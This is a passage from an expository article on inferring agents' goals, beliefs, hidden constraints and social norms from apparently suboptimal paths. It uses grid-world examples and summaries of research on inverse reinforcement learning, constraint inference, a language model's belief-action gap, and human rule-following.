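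What the agent does about this depends on whether it sees it coming. A naive agent assumes that its future self will weigh rewards as it does now. A sophisticated agent knows that its preferences will change. In the formal model, both calculate the value of an action a in state s like this:

value(a, s, d) = reward(a, s) / (1 + kd) + expected value of the next action, at delay d + 1

The naive agent predicts its next action using the delay d + 1, so it expects a distant temptation to be as weak at the moment of choice as it is now. The sophisticated agent uses a delay of zero, because the temptation will be immediate by then.

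We can reproduce both kinds of behaviour on the grid by putting a café at A and a doughnut stall at (3,0). Let k = 1, and suppose the agent values the café at 30 and a doughnut at 10. For simplicity, we assume walking has no penalty except the delay.

At the start, the café is worth 30/7 ≈ 4.3 and the doughnut stall 10/4 = 2.5, so the naive agent, whom Evans and colleagues call Alice, sets off for the café. At (3,0), the stall is worth 10 and the café 30/4 = 7.5, so she stops and buys a doughnut, having followed Path 1.

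Beth, the sophisticated agent, knows she would stop too, so she walks along row 1 instead, which takes 8 steps rather than 6. At the start, the café is then worth 30/9 = 3.3, which is still better than the stall. Even at (3,1), one step from the stall, the café is worth 6 and the doughnut only 5, so she keeps going.

An observer who assumes that all mistakes are random misreads both Alice and Beth. Alice took Path 1, the most efficient way to the stall, so she seems to have wanted a doughnut all along and to have made no mistake. The observer correctly concludes that Beth wanted the café, but treats two of her steps as mistakes. If the stall closed, the observer would expect Beth to wander as before, but she would walk straight to the café.

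Whether Beth's route is suboptimal depends on the standard. It is two steps longer than the shortest route on the map, but the shortest route would not have got her to the café.

With only one doughnut shop on the grid, Alice's path looks the same as that of someone who simply wanted a doughnut. Evans and colleagues avoid this by placing a second, identical doughnut shop closer to the start. Alice walks past the turning for the nearer shop, heads towards the vegetarian café and ends up in the farther doughnut shop. Her path is now suboptimal whether she wanted a doughnut or the café. A model that explains mistakes only as noise has to assume a lot of noise, while their model also considers that she may have been naive. If she was, she must have valued the café more than the doughnut, but not so much more that she could resist the doughnut when she passed it. On the example grid, the café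 must then be worth between 17.5 and 40.

In another example, an agent chooses a doughnut shop on two occasions and takes Beth's long route to the café on a third. A model with fixed preferences infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the third trip as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. Fifty people saw the same three trips, and 54% (±7 percentage points) of their judgements favoured the café. This is close to the model's figure but also to an even split, so it is weak evidence that people disregarded how often the agent chose each place.

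Two other experiments tested how people explain single trips. In one, 120 people who had already seen the agent go to the café twice rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the other, 71 people saw one of the two paths without this history and wrote their own explanations, which more often mentioned a false belief or an ordinary preference. They suggested that Alice did not know about the nearer shop or liked the farther one better, and that Beth was going to a noodle shop and found it closed. The model ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation fits these paths only within a narrow range of values. People seem to infer temptation mainly when they already know what the agent prefers.

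### False beliefs about how the world works

The beliefs in these examples concern facts about the map, such as whether a shop is open, but an agent can also be wrong about what its own actions do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) call an agent's beliefs about how actions change the world its internal dynamics. For instance, a player who underestimates gravity will fire a spacecraft's engine too late. This timing is poor in the real game but could be nearly right if gravity were as weak as the player believes.

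Their method starts from tasks in which the observer already knows the agent's reward. It models the agent's choices with a softmax over Q, the value the agent expects from each action:

Q(s, a) = expected reward + discount × V(next state)

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over every available action

The next state in the first formula is the one the agent expects, which may differ from the actual next state. The method searches for internal dynamics that make the agent's observed actions as probable as possible while keeping Q consistent with these formulas. The observer can then use the agent's inferred beliefs about what its actions do to infer rewards in new tasks.

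Knowing the rewards is not enough to identify the beliefs. Suppose the observer has only seen the agent go to A. Then the agent might believe that every move takes it directly to A, in which case no action it took could count as a mistake. Reddy and colleagues reduce this problem in two ways:

- They observe the agent on several tasks. A belief that every move leads to A cannot explain why the agent acts differently when it wants B.
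- They can assume that the agent expects only outcomes that some real action could produce. An agent may confuse the controls for left and right, but it does not expect to jump across the map.

The first test of the method used simulated users who misunderstood the controls of a 7-by-7 grid. The inferred beliefs became more accurate with more tasks, and they were easier to learn when the controls were mixed up in the same way on every square. Restricting the expected outcomes helped with this consistent confusion but had mixed effects when the confusion varied from square to square. In another simulation, the user ignored inertia and kept overshooting the target. The method correctly inferred that the user believed the keys controlled speed directly, when they actually controlled acceleration.

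The researchers then used the beliefs they had inferred for the simulated users to infer unknown rewards. A standard method learned the wrong rewards when it assumed the users' beliefs were correct, but learned accurate rewards when it used the inferred beliefs. Inferring beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. This would be expected from Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot separate beliefs from rewards in general.

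In one test, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft to a landing site between two flags. They played 45 rounds without assistance software and 45 with it, in varying order. Their unassisted play fitted a slower version of the game better than the real one, as if they expected weaker forces. For each action a player took, the software used these inferred beliefs to work out where the player expected the craft to go, then chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game.

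With assistance, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also switched between actions more often, 84 times a minute instead of 18.

This shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. Assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped players whose main problem was slow reactions. Slow reactions could also have made their play look suited to a slower game. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to calculate. The error would then be in their planning, although it would look the same as a false belief.

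### When the agent has the right information

Researchers can look for a language model's beliefs inside the model as well as in its behaviour. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 200 trajectories (3,194 steps in total) in which gpt-oss-20b moved through a 9-by-9 grid written as text. The model had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it saw the whole grid and whether it had the key, then reasoned in writing and chose a direction.

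To estimate what the model believed, Okcu and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes estimated its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate its preferences, they gave each state a value so that the model's own choices would look as sensible as possible. They could then calculate how much value the model lost by its choice, called regret, and divide this into two parts:

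expected regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect state information

The belief-action gap is the loss from not taking the best action given the agent's belief. The value of perfect state information is how much better the agent could expect to do if it knew the true state before choosing.

For example, suppose an agent at (3,0) is unsure whether a wall blocks the way east. A step east is worth 10 if the way is clear and 0 if it is not, while a step north is worth 6 either way. If the agent is 80% sure the way is clear, east is worth 8 on average. Going north then leaves a belief-action gap of 2, and knowing whether the wall is there would be worth another 1.2 on average. If the agent is only 30% sure, north is the best choice and the gap is zero. Whether the step north is a failure to act on a belief or a sensible response to doubt therefore depends on how confident the agent is that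 the way is clear.

Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities twice, first when they forced the model to answer before it had written any reasoning, and again after it had finished reasoning. The table also shows the 2,465 steps on which every probe was correct both times.

| Quantity | All steps, before reasoning | All steps, after reasoning | Probes correct, before reasoning | Probes correct, after reasoning |
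|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.676 | 0.554 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.514 | 0.288 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.163 | 0.266 |

The gap shrank after reasoning but did not disappear, even when the probes showed that the model's internal activity contained the right information. The improvement did not come from a more accurate internal representation of the grid. On states not seen in training, the probes' accuracy at identifying the exact position fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after it.

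Two other results support this. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the direction was blocked when the researchers asked separately. Its preferred action changed 682 times during reasoning, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether its answers about the current state were correct. However, the written reasoning strongly influenced which action the model preferred. When the researchers gave it part of its reasoning from a different decision, it usually preferred the action that went with that text.

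The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. On states held back from training, the estimated values predicted only 45.2% of the choices the model made after reasoning. Random guessing among the four directions would predict 25%. Some of the measured gap may come from poor estimates of what the model preferred. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, which makes the two figures harder to compare.

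Regret can also miss serious mistakes, because it depends on the agent's own beliefs and preferences. An agent that is certain a wall exists when it doesn't will have no regret about walking round it, and neither will an agent that wants the wrong thing and pursues it efficiently. To detect these failures, the observer has to compare the agent's beliefs with the real grid and its preferences with the assigned task. Okcu and colleagues could do both because they designed the grid and set the task, though they caution that their measurements alone do not identify the cause of each failure.

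### Judging agents by their own standard

Observers can sometimes allow for an agent's inefficiency without knowing its cause. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, propose that people learn how a particular agent usually moves and expect it to be efficient by that standard. In their first experiment, people quickly learned an agent's peculiar movements and discounted them when interpreting what it was doing. In the second, people explained what they saw in their own words. Whether they attributed superfluous movement to a goal depended on how efficient the agent was compared with its usual behaviour, not on the path's efficiency alone.

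On the grid, Path 2 can therefore have different explanations for two agents. Suppose the first has made a four-step loop on every earlier trip, whatever its destination, while the second has always walked straight. The loop is a habit for the first agent, but the second agent's loop needs another explanation, such as something of interest at (3,2). Masters and Sardina's rationality measure does not reflect this difference. An observer could account for it by subtracting each agent's usual excess from its excess on the current trip, which leaves 0 for the first agent and 4 for the second.

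The subtraction makes it easier to infer what an agent wants, but it can hide a persistent mistake. The first agent may have an injury, or it may have misunderstood the controls on its first day and never corrected the error. Its usual excess is four steps in both cases, but explaining the controls could eliminate those steps only in the second.

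## Constraints the observer does not see

An agent may take extra steps for reasons the observer cannot see. If it is injured, it may already be taking the best route its body allows. If it walks round an empty-looking square, it may know that the floor there is wet or that a guard would turn it back.

### The cheapest path the agent can use

A path is constrained-optimal for a goal if it is the shortest path to that goal that the agent is able and allowed to take. Suppose the agent walks east to (2,0), steps up to (2,1), continues to (4,1), steps down to (4,0) and walks on to A. This takes 8 steps, but the direct route takes 6, so the rationality measure is 6/8 = 0.75. If (3,0) is off limits, no route to A takes fewer than 8 steps, and the measure rises to 8/8 = 1.

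*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general definition. Each action in each state has a reward and a violation cost, and the agent has a budget for violations. The best behaviour maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total violation cost within the budget. The constraint is hard if the budget is zero, so the agent never breaks it, and soft if the budget is positive, so the agent can sometimes break it.

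Neither forbidden squares nor steep ground can justify the loop in Path 2, because the agent could still have left the loop out. The loop could be necessary only under a constraint that depends on time or on earlier events, such as the gates that open after the seventh step. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints on the order of events, but most methods infer only which states and actions are always forbidden.

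### Maximum likelihood constraint inference

Glen Chou, Dmitry Berenson and Necmiye Ozay, in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), look for paths that would have served the agent better than the one it took. If the agent could have used such a path but didn't, something on it may be forbidden. This often leaves several possible constraints. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how much each would raise the probability of the observed paths. The observer needs to know the agent's reward, which on the grid means its goal and the cost of each step. The method then works as follows:

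1. Model an agent with no hidden constraints. The probability of each whole path is proportional to exp(β × reward), so shorter paths to the goal are more likely.
2. For each square, calculate the probability that this agent would visit it at least once.
3. Set aside every square that appears in an observed path. Forbid whichever remaining square has the highest probability of a visit.
4. Remove all paths through that square and rescale the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1.
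5. Repeat from step 2 until the next constraint would improve the fit too little to be worth adding.

The same procedure can compare forbidden squares with forbidden actions or types of terrain. If a constraint rules out paths with total probability p, each remaining path becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely. The likelihood of N independent remaining paths rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p)^N.

Suppose that, without constraints, the agent has a 60% chance of passing through (3,0). Forbidding that square then makes a path that avoids it 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely, and ten independent paths that avoid it about 9,500 times as likely. Scobee and Sastry treat all constraint sets as equally probable beforehand, but an observer could also start with a low prior that a square is forbidden. The last column below assumes a 1% prior for (3,0).

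| Independent paths that avoid (3,0) | Increase in likelihood | Probability that (3,0) is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 times | 2% |
| 3 | 16 times | 14% |
| 5 | 98 times | 50% |
| 10 | 9,537 times | 99% |

Ten agents that chose their routes independently give much more evidence than one agent that turned north at (2,0) on its first trip and has followed the same route ever since.

### Stopping before everything unvisited is forbidden

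If the observer can infer any set of forbidden squares and moves, the best-fitting set always includes everything the agent didn't do. Any path that never revisits a square would then be the only one possible, and therefore optimal. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the improvement falls below a threshold. They measure improvement by the fall in KL divergence, which reflects how far the model's predictions are from the observed paths.

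For a constraint that removes a share p of the remaining probability, this fall is −log(1 − p). Their preferred threshold of 0.1 therefore requires each constraint to remove at least 9.5% of the remaining probability. The formula doesn't include the number of observed paths, so the threshold gives little protection to an observer who has seen only one path.

The 8-step route shows the problem. Suppose β = 1 and the observer considers only routes that reach A within 8 steps. There are 61 of these, and those through (3,0) have 73% of the probability, so the method forbids that square first. Half of the 18 remaining routes pass to the south. The agent went north, so the method can also forbid (3,−1), which removes that half. Forbidding (1,1) and then (5,1) removes two thirds of the remaining routes each time, leaving only the observed one. The method has inferred four forbidden squares when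 one was enough to explain the detour. Observing more paths would help if they took different routes, because every square an agent visits is ruled out as a constraint.

Scobee and Sastry found the same pattern in a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where agents could also move diagonally. With fewer than ten paths and a very low threshold, the model fitted the paths closely, but many of its constraints were false. With 100 paths and a threshold of 0.1, it found a forbidden type of terrain, a forbidden action and forbidden squares. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which the agents would hardly ever have done because they were heading right.

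They also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor, using a reward function learned from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. They divided the floor into one-foot squares. The method detected the obstacle in the middle but also marked three clear squares. It left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked because the ones it had marked already made people unlikely to step on the others.

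### Soft constraints and continuous movement

If the agent walks through (3,0) once, a method that infers hard constraints can't forbid the square, even if the agent avoided it on 99 other trips. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) extends Scobee and Sastry's approach by learning a penalty for each violation instead of a ban. In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), the limit applies to the expected total violation along a path, so an agent can break the rule a little if it does so rarely. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how a neural network's output can represent the probability that a path is acceptable.

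Continuous movement raises a different difficulty, because the observer can't check every possible state in turn. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) divides a continuous system, such as a swinging pendulum, into a finite set of states and applies the original method to those. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network to judge whether each combination of state and action is allowed. They call the problem inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Training alternates between two stages:

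- A simulated agent learns to earn as much of the known reward as it can while respecting the network's current constraints.
- The network compares this agent's paths with the expert's, and lowers its rating of whatever the agent does more often than the expert. A penalty discourages it from forbidding more than it needs to.

In one example, an expert takes the longer of two bridges because a lion is on the shorter one. An agent trained in a simulator without the lion would choose the shorter bridge. If it saw the expert's apparently wasteful route, it could learn to avoid that bridge without knowing why.

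Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, a two-legged HalfCheetah and a four-legged Ant. Both could earn reward more easily by moving backwards, but the experts were not allowed beyond a line behind the starting point. The method matched the experts' performance on both robots, as did a variant of an established imitation method. The researchers then applied the constraints each method had learned from the Ant to two other robots, a simple point that moved in a circle and an Ant with two disabled legs. Only the new method's constraints allowed these robots to perform as well as experts. The imitation method's constraints forbade so much that the robots broke no rules but earned less than robots trained without constraints.

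### Better routes the agent did not take

In many of these methods, the learning agent has to explore, and it may break the hidden constraint while exploring. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by using only the expert's paths. They use these paths to learn a model of how actions change the state, then make small random changes to the expert's actions inside the model. If a change would have earned a higher reward, including expected future reward, they treat the new path as an example of forbidden behaviour.

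They prove that this is correct under ideal conditions. If the expert's path is the best one allowed, any path from the same point that scores higher must break a constraint. For example, the direct route to A scores higher than the 8-step route. The agent visited every square on the direct route except (3,0), so that must be the forbidden one. If the agent had instead walked along row 1 all the way from (0,1) to (6,1), any of the five squares between the start and A could be the forbidden one. A detour that skips more of the direct route can therefore leave the observer less sure where the constraint is.

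Zhang and colleagues tested the method in four simulated mazes by comparing the predicted forbidden area with the real one. The overlap between the two, divided by the total area they covered, averaged 0.71. ICSDICE, an earlier method, scored 0.43, even though it also had access to paths that might break the constraint. A vehicle that planned its routes with the new constraints spent 4 to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14 to 21% for ICSDICE. On five simulated robot tasks, violations were 35 to 97% lower.

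These results depend on the experts being close to optimal. If an agent takes the 8-step route out of carelessness, the method will wrongly learn to forbid the direct route, even though it is better.

Agents can also avoid a place because they dislike it. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to separate such preferences from constraints by observing agents with different preferences. Their method, MOCI, sorts unlabelled paths into groups, estimates each group's preferences and looks for squares whose removal raises the combined likelihood of all the groups' paths. In one test, 10 paths came from an agent that liked grass and 10 from one that liked rocks, and neither agent could enter water. MOCI correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some dry squares that neither agent had visited.

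On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an extension of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for inverse constrained reinforcement learning. If each square is either forbidden or allowed, these errors correspond to about one, six and nine wrong squares. But modelling different preferences explains little of the improvement. In a separate comparison, MOCI's error was 0.027 with one set of preferences and 0.023 with two.

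Shah and colleagues also explain that an unvisited square changes the likelihood a lot if it lies on a good route, but hardly at all if it is at the edge of the map. Among the routes to A of at most 8 steps, only 1.5% of the probability passes through (−1,0), the square behind the start, so ten paths that avoid it raise the likelihood of a constraint there by a factor of only 1.16. None of those routes passes through (3,2), so avoiding that square provides no evidence.

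### A ban or a high price

Even when agents clearly avoid a busy square, the observer may not be able to tell whether they can't enter it or prefer not to. Suppose entering (3,0) carries a penalty of w steps. Counting the penalty, the direct route to A is 6 + w steps long, and the way round is 8. An agent that always takes the shortest route by this count will avoid the square whenever w is greater than 2, just as it would if the square were forbidden.

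A little randomness in the agent's behaviour doesn't help the observer much in telling a ban from a penalty. In the 60% illustration, a penalty of 5 with β = 1 reduces the share of trips through (3,0) to 1%. Ten trips in a row would then avoid the square about 90% of the time, so seeing ten such trips barely favours a ban over a penalty. The observer learns more when the detour gets longer. If new walls add 20 steps to the detour, an efficient agent will walk through (3,0) if it faces a penalty of 5, but not if it faces a ban.

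*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen et al., 2024) uses this similarity to replace the search for constraints with an ordinary search for rewards, which is easier to run and did as well as or better than earlier methods on simulated robots. A related post, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, describes the two problems as equivalent for a broad class of constraints. However, *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that folding constraints into the reward is simpler but makes the result generalise less well to new environments. For example, a penalty of 5 is enough to keep an agent out of (3,0) on the current grid, but not after the walls are added.

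A learned constraint may not carry over to new circumstances either. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint inference tends to recover all the states from which a violation is inevitable, not just the violation itself. For a driver in a forest, these include positions and speeds at which it is too late to avoid a tree. An expert who avoids only the trees and one who avoids every such state have the same best behaviour, so an observer cannot tell them apart, however many safe paths it sees.

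Suppose (3,0) is a hole and (2,0) is covered in ice that slopes towards it. Careful agents will avoid both squares, and the observer will conclude that both are forbidden. An agent with spiked shoes could cross (2,0) safely, but the observer would think it was breaking a rule. The constraint that Anwar and colleagues transferred from the Ant to the point robot may have been less prone to this problem, because for that test they trained the network only on the Ant's position.

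### When the goal is hidden too

Nearly all of these methods assume that the observer knows the agent's reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) learns a probability distribution over possible constraints instead of a single answer, but it also assumes a known reward. MOCI learns preferences about terrain, but in its tests all the agents had the same start and destination. An observer who doesn't know the destination has to weigh goals and constraints against each other.

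After the first three steps of the 8-step route, the agent is at (2,1). An observer who knows that the agent wants A can already suspect a constraint, because the step north would be wasted on the open grid. An observer who thinks the goal could also be C has no reason to suspect one, because the path so far is optimal for C.

After the fourth step, to (3,1), the path has an excess of 2 for A, 6 for B and 2 for C, so it is now suboptimal for every candidate goal. One forbidden square at (3,0), (4,0) or (5,0) would remove the excess for A. Removing the excess for C would take at least two, such as (1,6) and (2,5), which block the direct approaches to C. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how to penalise larger sets of constraints, and such a penalty would favour A here. When the agent steps back down to (4,0), (3,0) is the only forbidden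 square that could still explain the path on its own.

The method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) doesn't need the agents' rewards. The agents can have different goals but must respect the same limits, like drivers on different routes. If two ways of behaving both keep the expected constraint violation within a limit, so does any random mixture of them. The observer can therefore treat mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours as safe and everything else as possibly unsafe, even if the agents are inefficient. But this only identifies behaviour that is safe to copy, so the observer can't use it to tell whether an agent's detour was necessary.

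To decide that, the observer needs an assumption about how efficient the agent is. Chou, Berenson and Ozay allow for paths that are worse than the best one by a limited amount, as does *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024). The 8-step route to A is a third longer than the 6-step minimum, so it is no evidence of a constraint if the observer expects agents to take up to a third more steps than necessary. If the observer expects no wasted steps, the two extra steps prove that there is a constraint.

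## Social norms: telling a rule from a preference or a mistake

A group's rules, like a wall or an injury, can make an agent take a longer route. A diner carries a tray across the room before leaving. A customer who wants to reach the counter walks away from it to join the back of the queue. A pedestrian goes round a lawn that would be easy to cross. None of the three could have done better without breaking a rule, though they all seem to waste effort.

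A norm applies to every member of a group, whereas a constraint may affect only one agent. Members can break a norm, and others may punish them for it. On the grid, a rule against walking on grass at (3,0) makes the 8-step route the shortest lawful way to A, just as a forbidden square would. Norms can also require an action. If everyone going east must first sign in at (3,2), Path 2 becomes the start of a shortest lawful route to A.

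### What people do when nobody is watching

People follow norms for different reasons. They may have internalised the norm, so that breaking it feels wrong. They may fear a sanction, such as a fine or a scolding. Or they may care what others will think of them. Suppose going round the grass at (3,0) costs two extra steps. An agent will go round if

discomfort at breaking the rule + (chance of punishment × its severity) + value of the good opinion lost > 2

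where every quantity is measured in steps. If only one term is large, the agent's behaviour depends on who is present:

| Reason for going round | Nobody can see | A stranger can see but not punish | A guard can punish but has a fixed opinion of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internalised norm | Goes round | Goes round | Goes round |
| Fear of sanction | Crosses | Crosses | Goes round |
| Concern for opinion | Crosses | Goes round | Crosses |

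An observer can therefore learn more from a hidden camera than from a visible one. But an agent can have several motives at once. If each term is worth 1 step, the total is 3 when someone is watching and 1 when nobody is, so the agent crosses the grass when alone even though it has partly internalised the rule.

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, explain conformity by intrinsic respect for rules, outside incentives, social expectations and social preferences. They ran four series of online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the baseline experiments, 55 to 70% conformed to an arbitrary rule that was costly to follow. An observer who sees someone take a detour should therefore not assume that it must benefit anyone. In the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Molleman says that people follow rules partly because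 they sincerely believe the rules are legitimate and partly because they want to live up to what they think others expect. Someone who wants to live up to those expectations might walk around the grass even if the others will never find out, so concern for expectations is not quite the same as concern for reputation.

### Taking the long road to be seen

In *Taking others for granted*, Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg studied reputation with a task in which 99 participants travelled to a work meeting. A computer-controlled character asked them to deliver an item to a friend on the way. The character could see which road they took but not whether they made the delivery.

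| Option | Road | Item delivered | What the character learns | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Longest | Yes | It was delivered | Misses the meeting |
| B | Middle | Yes | Nothing certain | Misses part of the meeting |
| C | Middle | No | Nothing certain | Slightly late |
| D | Shortest | No | It was not delivered | On time |

Options A and B both deliver the item, but A takes longer, and its only added effect is that the character knows the participant delivered it. An observer who thought the participant wanted only to deliver the item and get to work would call A suboptimal. Someone who chooses A is showing what they care about, unlike a robot that exaggerates its movements to show where it is going.

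Btesh and colleagues model the choice with this utility:

α × own reward + β × the other's reward − δ × gap between the opinion the other will form and the opinion the agent wants them to have

They measure the gap with KL divergence. The last term has little influence if the other person already holds the desired opinion, will not change their mind or cannot see what happens. To test this, the researchers varied how much the character trusted the participant and how easily its opinion changed. In the next table, lateness runs from 1 for the shortest option to 4 for the longest.

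| Condition | Average lateness | Item delivered |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | 2.53 | 50% |
| Medium trust | 3.02 | 79% |
| Low trust | 3.06 | 77% |
| Opinion changes easily | 3.03 | 79% |
| Opinion changes less easily | 2.84 | 69% |
| Opinion never changes | 2.74 | 63% |

Average lateness was 2.87 when the character was present and 1.92 when it was absent. Even the lower average was above 1, so some participants still took a longer option when nobody could see them.

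The full model explained 62% of the variation in choices, compared with 25% without the term for reputation, but it fitted about half of the participants well (76%) and the rest poorly (22%). The character's face showed how much it trusted the participant, but participants may have read an unhappy face as displeasure. They had also practised with feedback, so they may have learned which road suited which character without reasoning about the character's beliefs.

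### Finding a norm by comparing plans

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes how a newcomer could work out a society's norms by watching agents who obey them. Many earlier methods rely on seeing someone sanctioned for breaking a rule, which provides little evidence in a society where almost everyone complies.

Their example is a traveller going from Aberdeen to Paris where a norm forbids passing through London on any journey. A planner that knows only the available connections may send the traveller through London, which reaches Paris but breaks the norm. To see how the newcomer could discover the norm, suppose there are also connections through Amsterdam and Dublin. The algorithm works as follows:

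1. Recognise the goal. The newcomer has a library of plans that break large tasks into smaller ones. It matches the observed actions to a plan, much as a parser finds the grammatical structure of a sentence. The first traveller goes through Amsterdam, and the newcomer identifies the task as travelling from Aberdeen to Paris.
2. Record what the traveller did. Passing through Amsterdam becomes a possible obligation. It can't be prohibited, because the basic algorithm assumes that nobody breaks a norm.
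3. Generate the alternatives. The planner lists every other plan with the same start and goal. These pass through London or Dublin, so both cities become possible prohibitions.
4. Repeat with more journeys. A second traveller goes through Dublin. That removes the obligation to visit Amsterdam and the prohibition on Dublin, and leaves London as the only city that travellers might have to avoid.

Being in Paris also stays on the list of possible obligations, because every journey to Paris ends there. Oren and Meneguzzi plan to look at ways to filter out obligations that exist only because the agent had no alternative.

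In the basic algorithm, a single traveller who goes through London permanently removes the prohibition. An extended version counts the evidence for and against each norm, and accepts the norm if the ratio of the two exceeds a threshold. Suppose nine travellers avoid London and one passes through it, and each time the planner finds one alternative through London. The ratio is 9 to 1, so the newcomer still accepts the prohibition if the threshold is 5. The published pseudocode never adds to the count against an obligation. It would need another step to do so when an agent completes a task without doing the supposedly required thing.

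The algorithm also ignores costs, so if travellers avoid London because the tickets are expensive, it will infer that going there is prohibited. Scobee and Sastry's method for inferring constraints takes into account how attractive the avoided route was. Oren and Meneguzzi mention an unpublished test in which a simpler version of the algorithm learned the rules of a simulated road network when every driver complied. With only a few journeys, it also produced many false obligations. They give no figures, so the test shows that the idea can work but not how reliably.

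### The goal has to come first

Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that the method depends heavily on recognising the right plan. This creates a circular problem, because the newcomer must know the goal to find the norm, but must infer the goal from a path that the norm has already shaped.

Suppose an agent going to A obeys the rule to sign in at (3,2). When it reaches the desk, its path has the smallest excess for C, so an observer who doesn't know the rule and relies on path costs will conclude that the agent probably wants C. The planner will then generate other routes to C, and the observer will infer a mistaken rule to explain why people going to C avoid the western columns.

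The algorithm takes completed journeys as input, which helps, but an agent that ends at A could still have had an errand at the desk. If the observer's library contains the plan "visit (3,2), then go to A", the recogniser may treat the visit as part of the goal. All the alternative plans will then include the desk, and nothing will show that the agent was obeying a rule that also applies to people with no errand there.

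An observer can partly avoid the circularity by starting with agents whose goals are obvious from other evidence, such as a delivery driver carrying an addressed parcel. If all these agents stop at the desk, the observer can treat stopping there as a rule when interpreting agents whose goals are less clear.

### One walker or many

A single agent's detour is weak evidence of a norm, because the agent may simply prefer the longer way. Suppose that 10% of people dislike walking on grass and always go round it, and that everyone else crosses it unless there is a rule. Suppose also that the observer gives a 1% prior to a rule that everyone obeys. The two explanations then compare like this:

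| Observation | No rule, only preferences | Rule | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person goes round once | 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 | 0.01 | Preference, 10 to 1 |
| The same person goes round five times | 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 | 0.01 | Preference, 10 to 1 |
| Two people go round | 0.99 × 0.1² = 0.0099 | 0.01 | About even |
| Three people go round | 0.99 × 0.1³ = 0.00099 | 0.01 | Rule, 10 to 1 |
| Five people go round | 0.99 × 0.1⁵ = 0.0000099 | 0.01 | Rule, about 1,000 to 1 |

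Five people each detouring around the grass is better evidence of a rule than one person doing so five times. One person's dislike of grass would explain all five of that person's detours, so the repeats don't help distinguish a rule from a preference. Without a rule, five different people would each need to have the same dislike. As with hidden constraints, this reasoning holds only if the people choose independently.

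The evidence is also stronger if the people have different goals. If everyone who goes round the grass is heading for A, they may all like a shop window along that route or have the same faulty map. People walking west to east share fewer such reasons with people walking south to north, so if both groups go round (3,0), the cause is probably something about the square itself.

Even so, it need not be a norm, because a puddle at (3,0) would make everyone go round too. Seeing what happens when someone doesn't go round helps to tell the two apart, since they may be told off if they have broken a norm but will get wet feet if there is a puddle.

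### How people infer a norm from compliance and complaint

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) describes a visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees someone carry a tray to the far end of the room. That person may enjoy returning trays, or a norm may require it. A second person leaves without returning a tray, and a third loudly tells the second off.

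Tan and Ong compare three models of how people might understand such scenes. Each includes a norm, an actor who can comply with it, and a judge who can object if the actor doesn't. The actor and the judge also have desires.

- Fully connected. The norm affects what people want, and both the norm and their desires affect what they do.
- Joint effect. The norm and desires both affect actions, but the norm doesn't change what people want.
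- Desire mediation. The norm affects actions only by changing what people want.

They also tested a version with only desires and another with only norms.

The experiment used 200 participants in the United States and two illustrated stories. In the first, which involves an obligation, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray, while Casey watches and can either ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the second, which involves a prohibition, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up.

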